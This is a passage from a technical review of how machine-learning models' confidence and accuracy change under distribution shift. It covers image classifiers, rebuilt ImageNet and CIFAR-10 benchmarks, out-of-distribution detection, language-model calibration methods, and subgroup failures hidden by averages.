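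## Controlled experiments on confidence as inputs change

To test whether ordinary models become less confident on inputs they get wrong, researchers change a trained model's test inputs by known amounts and compare its confidence with its accuracy at each step. The model stays the same, so any change in its confidence must come from the change in the inputs. These experiments use inputs that a real system might plausibly receive, whereas the ReLU theorem concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data.

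### The 2019 comparison

Most later work builds on an experiment by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), reported in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories. They tested the classifiers on 80 distorted versions of each test set, made with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. The distortions change the images but not their correct labels, so this is a covariate shift between the training and test data.

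For text, they trained a network to sort messages into ten discussion groups, then gave it messages from ten other groups and sentences from an unrelated collection. None of the network's options was correct for these texts, so its confidence should be low. They also used 37 million records of online adverts to test predictions of whether a user clicks. They created a shift in this data by randomly replacing values such as category codes at increasing rates.

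They compared these ways of getting a confidence from a network:

- The plain network's softmax probability, with no correction.
- Temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one constant chosen on held-out data.
- An *ensemble* of ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The confidence comes from the average of their probabilities.
- *Dropout*, which switches off a random selection of units. Repeating the prediction with different units off and averaging the results gives the confidence.
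- *Stochastic variational inference* (SVI), which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over weights drawn from those ranges.
- Cheaper versions of dropout and SVI that put the randomness only in the last layer.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, across all shifted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

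| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
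| SVI | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| Last-layer SVI | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 16.2 |

Accuracy and the quality of confidence estimates both got worse as the shift grew, for every method tested. Good calibration on the in-distribution test didn't usually carry over to shifted data. Several methods had similarly low errors on undistorted images and differed only when the distortion was strong, so a developer looking at the in-distribution test would have had little reason to prefer one to another.

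ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but other parts of the experiment do. Networks trained on handwritten digits had to label pictures of letters as digits, and they mostly did so with high confidence. Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks to assign DNA sequences to ten classes of bacteria, then added sequences from sixty other classes to the test data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

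### Why temperature scaling wears off

Guo and colleagues had shown that temperature scaling repairs much of the overconfidence of ordinary networks on in-distribution data. With a temperature $T$, the softmax formula becomes

$$\hat p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence. It never changes which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose $T$ on labelled held-out cases by minimising the average of $-\log \hat p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the right answer. This quantity is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability.

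Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and the two class scores differ by 4 on typical held-out pictures. Its confidence is 98%, but it's right only 90% of the time. Setting the temperature $T$ to 1.82 lowers the confidence to 90%, which matches the accuracy. Suppose blurring the pictures then reduces the score gap to 3 and the accuracy to 60%. The corrected confidence is now 84%, which is better than the uncorrected 95% but still 24 points too high. Matching the new accuracy would take a temperature of 7.4, which nobody could work out without labelled blurred pictures.

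The CIFAR-10 results follow this pattern. At the lower quartile of the distorted versions, temperature scaling had an ECE of 2.2 points, better than the ensemble's 3.1. At the upper quartile, its ECE was 18.0 points, worse than the ensemble's 11.0. On ad clicks, temperature scaling raised ECE at the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile.

### Why ensembles hold up better

On distorted pictures, ensembles were the most accurate method and had the lowest ECE when the distortion was strong. This is probably because separately trained networks agree on familiar inputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones. If three of five networks give "cat" a probability of 95% and the other two give it 5%, the average is 59%, even though each network is very sure of its answer. D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained networks diverge on pixelated pictures, and averaging them in an ensemble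 turns that divergence into lower confidence.

To test whether ensembles did better simply because they are bigger models, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters, the pattern detectors in each layer. Under medium and strong distortion, these networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals. Increasing the ensemble to fifty members helped a little, but five gave most of the benefit. Running five members takes about five times as much computation as running one.

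The ensembles' advantage depends on the measure and the data. On ad clicks, ensembles had the best Brier score at most strengths of shift, but their ECE was middling, and dropout did better at the median. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so it penalises vague predictions as well as miscalibrated ones. Also, averaging can help only where the members disagree. If all five networks have learned to recognise cows by the grass, they'll probably all be confident about the same wrong answer.

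### Newer image models

Ovadia and colleagues (2019) used image networks with 20 and 50 layers that were already a few years old. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with newer designs, including vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Some of the newest and most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, and their calibration worsened less on distorted pictures. The newer models' calibration still got worse as distortion increased, as in the 2019 results, but the 2019 figures are a poor guide to how miscalibrated a current image model will be.

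Calibration also depends on how long a model trains. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a 50-layer image network, a vision transformer and a language model with 8 billion parameters through training. In all three, ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. The 50-layer network gradually became almost as confident on images it had been unsure about early in training as on easy ones.

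Their remedy is to keep a copy of the early model and penalise later training for moving too far from its predictions and from the way it groups similar pictures. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, this cut the image network's ECE from 3.4 points to 0.5, with accuracy unchanged at about 94.6%. On the distorted pictures, the remedy had a lower ECE than most competing methods at every strength of distortion.

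### Low confidence as an alarm

A classifier with only the categories "cat" and "dog" must label a photograph of a bus as one or the other. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017), Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple check that treats an input as suspect if its highest softmax probability is low. They found that wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower confidence than correct answers, even when confidence is too high overall.

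Researchers usually set such an alarm so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, called the *false positive rate*. Lower is better. Good calibration on familiar data doesn't guarantee a low rate. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the method that cut ECE from 3.4 to 0.5 points reduced the false positive rate on pictures from a related collection, CIFAR-100, only from 60.9% to 59.9%.

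Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested what happens when an unfamiliar input contains a shortcut from the training data. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which 70% of the birds appeared against the matching background, water or land. Then they gave it pictures with no birds. Some were unrelated to the training pictures, such as house numbers and indoor scenes. Others were landscapes with water or land, like the backgrounds in the training pictures.

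With the *energy score*, which combines all the class scores, the alarm let through 37% of the ordinary unfamiliar images and 74% of the empty landscapes. With plain softmax confidence, it let through 48% and 75%. The network labelled 94% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 81% of the empty land scenes "landbird", which suggests that it relied on the background and so was confident even when the scene was empty.

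But the shortcut doesn't explain the whole difference. In another version of the experiment, each kind of bird appeared equally often on water and on land, so the background didn't help predict the bird. The alarm still let through 60% of the empty landscapes, compared with about 19% of the other images, probably because the landscapes resemble the training pictures. Making the background predictive in 70% of cases raised the share of landscapes let through from 60% to 74%, but results varied by about 12 points between training runs, and there were only four runs per setting.

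Ming and colleagues found a similar result with photographs of faces. They trained a classifier to recognise grey hair on data where 83% of the grey-haired people were men. It labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired, and the softmax alarm missed 84% of the bald men, compared with 23% of ordinary unfamiliar images. More sophisticated alarms helped much more with ordinary unfamiliar images than with images like the bald men or empty landscapes. One that compares the network's internal features with the typical features of each class missed under 1% of ordinary unfamiliar images in the bird experiment, but 69% of empty landscapes. The best of the five alarms still missed 58% of the landscapes.

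### Language models on hard and easy questions

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to the words of its answer, or by asking it for a number. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence as a number on six sets of questions. Stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 59%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

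Those tests differ in subject as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the actual probability. For a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

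The models adjusted their confidence too little. From the hardest version of the question to the easiest, the actual probability rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people and call it the *hard-easy effect*.

The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Their expected calibration error (ECE) on LifeEval averaged 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the six ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3 averaged 80% confidence but succeeded 53% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 53% confidence and succeeded 54% of the time. All eleven models are old, so the size of the gap may have changed. The more lasting result is that difficulty alone can produce both overconfidence and underconfidence.

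### Telling difficulty from shift

This makes many experiments on shifted data hard to interpret. If a model does well on its own test but is overconfident on another, the new questions may be unfamiliar or just harder. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the test the same and changing the training data.

Xie and colleagues adapted an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on the harder ARC-Challenge. Its ECE was 6.5 points on the easy set and 18.3 on the hard one. The same model adapted to ARC-Challenge itself had an ECE of 17.2 on the hard set, so nearly 11 of the 12 extra points came from the difficulty of the questions and about 1 from the mismatch between training and test.

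The calibrated version of the model was more sensitive to the mismatch between training and test data. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on ARC-Challenge was 3.6 points after training on ARC-Challenge and 9.3 after training on ARC-Easy. These two datasets are closely related, so a bigger change of subject could have a larger effect.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even cleaner test. The researchers chose two temperatures for each of four language models, one using multiple-choice questions like those in the test and the other using a general collection of instructions and answers. Temperature scaling doesn't change the models' answers, so accuracy was identical in all three columns of this table, which gives ECE in points.

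| Model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8 | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 27.4 |

Difficulty can't explain the difference between the last two columns. With a temperature fitted to the wrong data, two of the four models were worse calibrated than with no correction. The wrong temperature hardly harmed OLMo's calibration, but a developer would have had no way to predict that from the model beforehand.

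### Confidence methods on new subjects and languages

Other recent methods try to keep confidence reliable when inputs change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) introduces BASC, which is based on the observation that a model's answers to the same question tend to agree when they are right. BASC samples at least two answers to each of several hundred practice questions and records whether they match. It then learns to predict agreement from the model's internal state and uses that prediction as the confidence. The method doesn't need anyone to mark the answers, and once it is in use, it needs only one answer per question.

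The researchers tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and general questions. When training and test questions came from the same source, the trained method had an average ECE of 8.3 points, compared with 19.7 for confidence from word probabilities and 26.8 for confidence that the models stated. When the method was trained on one group of languages and tested on another, its ECE was 7.6 points against 13.5 for word probabilities. When it was trained on one set of general questions and tested on another, the figures were 15.7 against 29.0.

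The gain nearly vanished when the practice and test questions came from different sets of mathematics problems, with an ECE of 9.5 points against 10.1. A simpler version of BASC, which only adjusts the word probabilities, had been the best calibrated of the paper's methods when the practice and test questions matched. With different sets, its ECE was 14.0 points, so the models would have been better calibrated without it.

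Agreement among answers isn't a reliable sign of correctness in every model, because a model may make the same mistake every time. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to match its confidence to the agreement among ten of its answers, and its ECE rose from 17.0 to 43.2 points. This result doesn't directly contradict Zollo and colleagues, because the model was not a reasoning model and some of the questions came from a set built around common misconceptions, where repeated mistakes are likely.

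Hedna and colleagues' method, SECL, asks the model whether its answer is correct and compares the probability it gives to "True" with the same probability for alternative answers. When a detector finds that the model's outputs have become more uncertain, SECL trains the model while it is in use, over the next fifty questions, to adjust its stated confidence towards the result of this check. The researchers tested four small models on 2,000 questions covering four subjects, one subject after another. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 56% to 78%.

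With the subjects in reverse order, it fell by only 16% to 60%. For the larger Llama model, it fell from 22.5 points to 8.3 in the original order but only to 18.9 in reverse, and in deployment the order depends on what users ask. The detector reacts to rising uncertainty, so it may also miss new questions that the model answers wrongly but confidently.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems and rewarded accurate confidence as well as correct answers. Each model states its confidence before it starts working and again after it has answered. The reward for the final confidence $p$ is $1-(p-c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the average of the penalty $(p-c)^2$ is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$. This is smallest at $p=q$,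 so the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

They tested the models on new problems from the same mathematics collection and on three question sets from outside it: TriviaQA (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table shows ECE in points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Accuracy with CALIBER | Before this training | Reward for correct answers only | CALIBER |
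|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 20.8 | 21.1 | 2.8 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 27.6 | 31.7 | 8.2 |
| GPQA | 38% | 41.9 | 60.9 | 9.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 72.0 | 78.9 | 29.6 |

CALIBER helps on every test, including those on subjects it wasn't trained on. But its error grows tenfold from mathematics to obscure facts. Because accuracy also falls from 78% to 5%, the experiment can't separate the effect of shift from the effect of difficulty. The mathematics result also looks slightly better than it should, because the researchers used the same problems to decide which stage of training to keep.

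A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence carries no information about which answers are right. One of the rival methods trains the model to state a confidence before it starts working. With the larger model, this method had an ECE of only 2.3 points on mathematics, but the confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.51). The model was right 83% of the time, and the results are consistent with it giving about 80% confidence to everything. Accuracy was 62% and ECE 18 points on general knowledge, compared with 5% and 76 points on obscure facts. In both cases the two figures add up to about 80%. Average confidence would have hidden the drop in accuracy, as it did on the dashboard in the worked example.

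### Scoring that rewards guessing

The "correct answers only" column in the CALIBER table shows results for a standard way of training reasoning models. This training raised ECE on all four tests for both the smaller and the larger model. On obscure facts, the larger model was right 5% of the time and had an ECE of 94 points, which is possible only if it gave very high confidence to nearly all of its wrong answers. The reward ignored the stated confidence, so training did not penalize overconfidence.

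*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models create a similar problem by counting only correct answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and guessing never lowers a model's score. Imagine two models that both know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 300 and scores 70%. The other guesses, gets 30 of them right, and ranks higher with 73%, despite giving 270 wrong answers. Developers who compete on such scores therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

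They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the test and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then expects to earn

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, while answering with a 50% chance loses 1.

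### Artificial shifts and real ones

In the image experiments, Ovadia and colleagues increased the distortion one step at a time and found that calibration got worse. This shows that the distortion caused the decline, but the distortion isn't necessarily realistic. Heavy blur removes information, so even an ideal classifier would get some pictures wrong, and the results again combine the effects of unfamiliar images and harder ones. The distorted test sets also keep the same proportion of each category, whereas a real system may get blurrier pictures and a different mix of subjects at once.

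Replacing advert data with random values is even less like real change. When a new advertiser appears, its code arrives with its own products and customers rather than at random. Ovadia and colleagues say their procedure only "coarsely simulates" how categories appear and disappear.

The choice of artificial shift can change which method looks best. On handwritten digits, SVI had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test but beat every other method by a wide margin when the researchers rotated the digits or moved them sideways by a large amount. On ad-click prediction, however, SVI had an ECE of 25 points, while the plain network's median was under 10.

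## Newly collected test sets and what they did to published scores

Researchers collect new test data to see how models cope with shifts that nobody designed. Some rebuild a well-known test from fresh data, following the original procedure as closely as they can. Others leave certain places, times or groups of people out of the training data and test on those. Most of these studies report accuracy but not confidence, so they show how far a developer can rely on a published score, but not whether the models' confidence fell along with their accuracy.

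### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test pictures for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for both. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the original. Paid students had labelled the original set, and two of the researchers labelled the new one. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels under much the same instructions. They then tested existing models on the new pictures. The table shows the accuracy of a few of these models in per cent.

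| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

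Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet loss equalled about five years of progress at the time. The order of the models hardly changed. PNASNet fell from first to third on ImageNet, but it was less than a tenth of a point behind first place. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times its original accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a one-point gain on the original test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one.

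Sampling error can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 pictures it is about 1 point. Developers had also tried so many designs on the old pictures that their models might have overfitted to them. Later models had been through more of this tuning, so overfitting should have made them gain less on the new pictures than on the old, but they gained more. Recht and colleagues point out that this doesn't exclude a form of overfitting that causes about the same drop in every model.

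Recht and colleagues favoured the explanation that the new pictures were slightly harder. The online workers saw grids of 48 candidate pictures and selected those that showed a given object. The share of workers who select a picture is its *selection frequency*, and a low one usually means that the object is hard to recognise. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of candidates. The version used in the table was matched to the original test and had an average selection frequency of 0.73. Accuracy on it fell by an average of 11.8 points. In the version with an average selection frequency of 0.85, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, and in the version with 0.93 it rose by 2.1. All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, and a developer could have published any of them as the test, so the reported scores could have differed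 by up to about 14 points on average.

### A flaw in the matching

Accuracy fell by nearly 12 points on the matched version, even though it was meant to be as easy to recognise as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that it was harder. They compare the problem to sorting coins. Suppose one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of their next ten flips will be tails.

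Recht and colleagues had estimated each picture's selection frequency from about ten workers. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality check, while the Flickr candidates included many poor ones. A candidate that seven out of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to have been lucky than an ImageNet picture with the same result. Engstrom and colleagues worked this out in a simplified model where the true selection frequencies of the candidates follow a bell-like curve with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $n$ workers per picture, the matched test is a mixture:

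$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;\text{(like the original)}\;+\;\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;\text{(like the unfiltered candidates)}.$$

With ten workers and $\alpha=\beta=2$, the unfiltered part is 4/14, or 29%.

Engstrom and colleagues showed the pictures to new workers, 40 for each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

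So most of the ImageNet drop came from harder pictures rather than from models failing on pictures as easy as the old ones. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) also traces much of the accuracy loss on shifted image tests to a larger share of confusing pictures. But pictures that are harder for models aren't always harder for people. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones.

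### Testing on new cameras and new fields

A remade test is meant to resemble the old one, but products are often used in settings that differ in obvious ways from their training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets for this situation. One of them, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras, and models must identify the animal from a list of 182 species. They train on photographs from more than 200 of the cameras and are tested on photographs from others. A new camera has different light, angles, vegetation and mix of animals, so both the images and the frequency of each species change at once.

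The researchers scored models by *macro F1*. The F1 score for a species combines the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct with the share of that species' animals that the model finds. Macro F1 averages these scores, giving rare and common species equal weight. Standard models of the time scored 47.0 out of 100 on new photographs from cameras in the training data and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras.

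The researchers divided the many cameras at random, so the new ones are unlikely to have taken harder photographs. Uneven difficulty was a real concern for another of the datasets, in which a model finds the heads of wheat plants in pictures of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat is harder to count. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model with some pictures from the test regions mixed into its training data, and tested both models on those regions. The second model reached 63.3% accuracy and the ordinary one 49.6%. Since both were tested on the same kind of field, most of the 13.7-point gap must come from the ordinary model's unfamiliarity with those regions.

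All ten WILDS datasets show a clear drop, but Koh and colleagues chose them for that reason. They also examined data where the shift did little harm, including road scenes from different locations and product reviews from different categories, and left these out of the benchmark. WILDS is therefore evidence that ordinary changes of place or time can greatly reduce accuracy, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

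### Why the ranking can survive

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern as in the remade tests on many other datasets. When they plotted models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on an in-distribution test, the points lay close to a line. This held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for satellite images and for the wildlife cameras, across different network designs, training times and amounts of training data. The relation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals. Where the relation is strong, a developer can use an ordinary test to pick the model that will do best after the shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends this to predicting accuracy without labels, which the next section covers.

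Nothing in the theory requires such a line. The bound by Ben-David and colleagues allows two models with the same in-distribution score to have very different errors in deployment. Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how a line could arise anyway. Each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each model has a skill $s$, and the model gets the picture right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

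$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Harder pictures raise $\mu$ and lower every model's accuracy, but the model with the higher skill stays ahead. Suppose the fraction in brackets is 2 for a strong model and 1 for a weak one, which gives accuracies of 97.7% and 84.1%. If harder pictures lower both fractions by 0.4, the accuracies fall to 94.5% and 72.6%. The strong model loses about 3 points and the weak one nearly 12, similar to the losses of the best and worst CIFAR-10 models in the table.

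Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It makes the strong assumption that a single number describes how good a model is on every picture.

Rankings of AI agents have been checked less thoroughly. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance, and organisers scored them on a public test and a hidden one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two tests put the teams in the same order. For planning tasks, the correlation was 0.69 among 20 teams, although hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. For execution tasks, it was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the plausible range runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so we can conclude almost nothing from it. The paper also cites the remade ImageNet test as evidence that rankings change substantially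 under a modest shift, but Recht and colleagues found that the rankings stayed largely the same.

### When the better score belongs to the worse model

A shortcut breaks the assumption of a single skill, because it helps on some pictures and hurts on others. For example, one animal classifier might use only the animal's shape and be right 90% of the time on any background. Another might also use the background and be right on 99% of animals in their usual surroundings, but on 50% of animals anywhere else.

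| Where the classifiers are tested | Animals in usual surroundings | Shape only | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution test | 90% | 90% | 94.1% |
| A similar park | 85% | 90% | 91.7% |
| A very different park | 50% | 90% | 74.5% |

The classifier that uses the background scores higher on the in-distribution test. Choosing it is right for the similar park, but for the very different park that choice lowers the score by more than 15 points.

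In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for and found cases where models that performed better in-distribution (ID) performed worse out-of-distribution (OOD). Their main case is Camelyon17, where a model has to spot tumour tissue in slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. They started from ten networks that other researchers had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten further seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave a thousand ordinary models. They also trained 24,000 models with a method that pushes models trained side by side to rely on different features.

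Among the ordinary models built on the same network, higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals mostly went with lower accuracy on the new one. The deliberately varied models covered a wider range, and their accuracy on the new hospital rose with accuracy on the familiar ones and then fell, as if training had gone past the best point.

Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed this reversal because of the models they chose. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks, the reversal disappeared from their own data. They found reversals to some extent on four of five further datasets. One of these, a set of bird pictures on land and water backgrounds, is weaker evidence about natural shifts because researchers created it by changing the backgrounds.

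In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe how noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can also turn the relation negative. A shortcut makes this more likely because it tends to crowd out the real signal.

These findings don't overturn the results of Miller and colleagues, who had already reported that Camelyon17 fits the line poorly. In-distribution accuracy varied very little among the ordinary models that Teney and colleagues trained, and the reversal became obvious only once they added the deliberately varied ones. The practical risk is greatest in fine choices, such as when to stop training, where developers routinely pick the version that scores highest on in-distribution data. This always discards versions with slightly lower in-distribution accuracy, even though one of them may be much better after the shift.

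### Groups that an average hides

In the similar park, the classifier that uses the background has the higher average accuracy, but it gets half of the animals in unusual surroundings wrong, while the other classifier gets only a tenth of them wrong. Someone who saw only the average over the whole park would conclude that the ordinary test had picked the right model, and would not learn about the errors on animals in unusual surroundings.

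If evaluators know which group each example belongs to, they can score the groups separately. One WILDS dataset contains online comments that a model must label as toxic or not. Koh and colleagues scored the toxic and the harmless comments separately for each of eight identities that a comment might mention, such as "Muslim" or "female". A standard model labeled 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. Training that concentrates on the worst group raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

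Often nobody knows which groups to look for. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for them automatically. They train between 710 and 4,200 models on the same data, varying the design and the training settings. For every model they record its accuracy on an in-distribution test, and which cases in the shifted test it gets right. Then a program looks for a subset of $S$ shifted cases on which the better models do worse:

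$$\min_{\text{subset of size } S}\ \operatorname{corr}\bigl(\text{in-distribution accuracy},\ \text{accuracy on the subset}\bigr).$$

There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the program gives each case a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights step by step to lower the correlation, and adds a penalty if the weights don't sum to $S$.

Models trained on data from several hospital systems had to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones in a collection from elsewhere. Across all 71,433 X-rays, accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy, with a correlation of 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of them, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse. Of the subsets where the correlation reversed, this one made up the largest share of its test set. The others made up about half of the comment dataset, about a quarter of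 a set of wildlife photographs, and only 6% of a test in which models trained on photographs and other pictures had to recognise objects in sketches.

### Does the search create what it finds?

Searching through enough subsets will turn up a negative correlation even in random noise. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the subset with one set of models and computing the correlation with others, so that a pattern due only to quirks of the first set would disappear. The negative correlation remained, though it was weaker when the two sets had no type of network in common. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the whole test. Subsets of the cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the search isn't just picking out hard or mislabelled cases.

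These checks make it unlikely that the reversal is noise, but they test new models on the same patients. The program chose the X-rays after seeing which models got them right, and no hospital treats only those 55,000 patients. To use the finding, a hospital would need a description of the group that it could apply to its next patient, and the descriptions so far are weak. One category of lung-lining conditions appears in 68% of the selected X-rays, compared with 61% of all of them. When the researchers asked language models to describe what set the selected photographs apart, the answers were inconsistent.

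A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a difference. Suppose model A is right on 70% of the selected X-rays and 95% of the rest, while model B is right on 73% and 70%. If the selected X-rays make up 77% of the total, A scores 75.8% overall and B scores 72.3%. A is less accurate on most of the X-rays, but only by 3 points, and it is 25 points more accurate on the rest. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, a news article from the researchers' institute, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, but those models could still have been only slightly less accurate than the others on those patients.

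Vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures, didn't show the reversal when Salaudeen and colleagues tested them without further training. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because the models may have seen both kinds of data in training or neither. They also softened their main claim. One version of the paper says the positive correlation is "often" a result of averaging over mixed cases, while the conference proceedings abstract says only that it "can be".

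### Shifted tests that miss the shortcut

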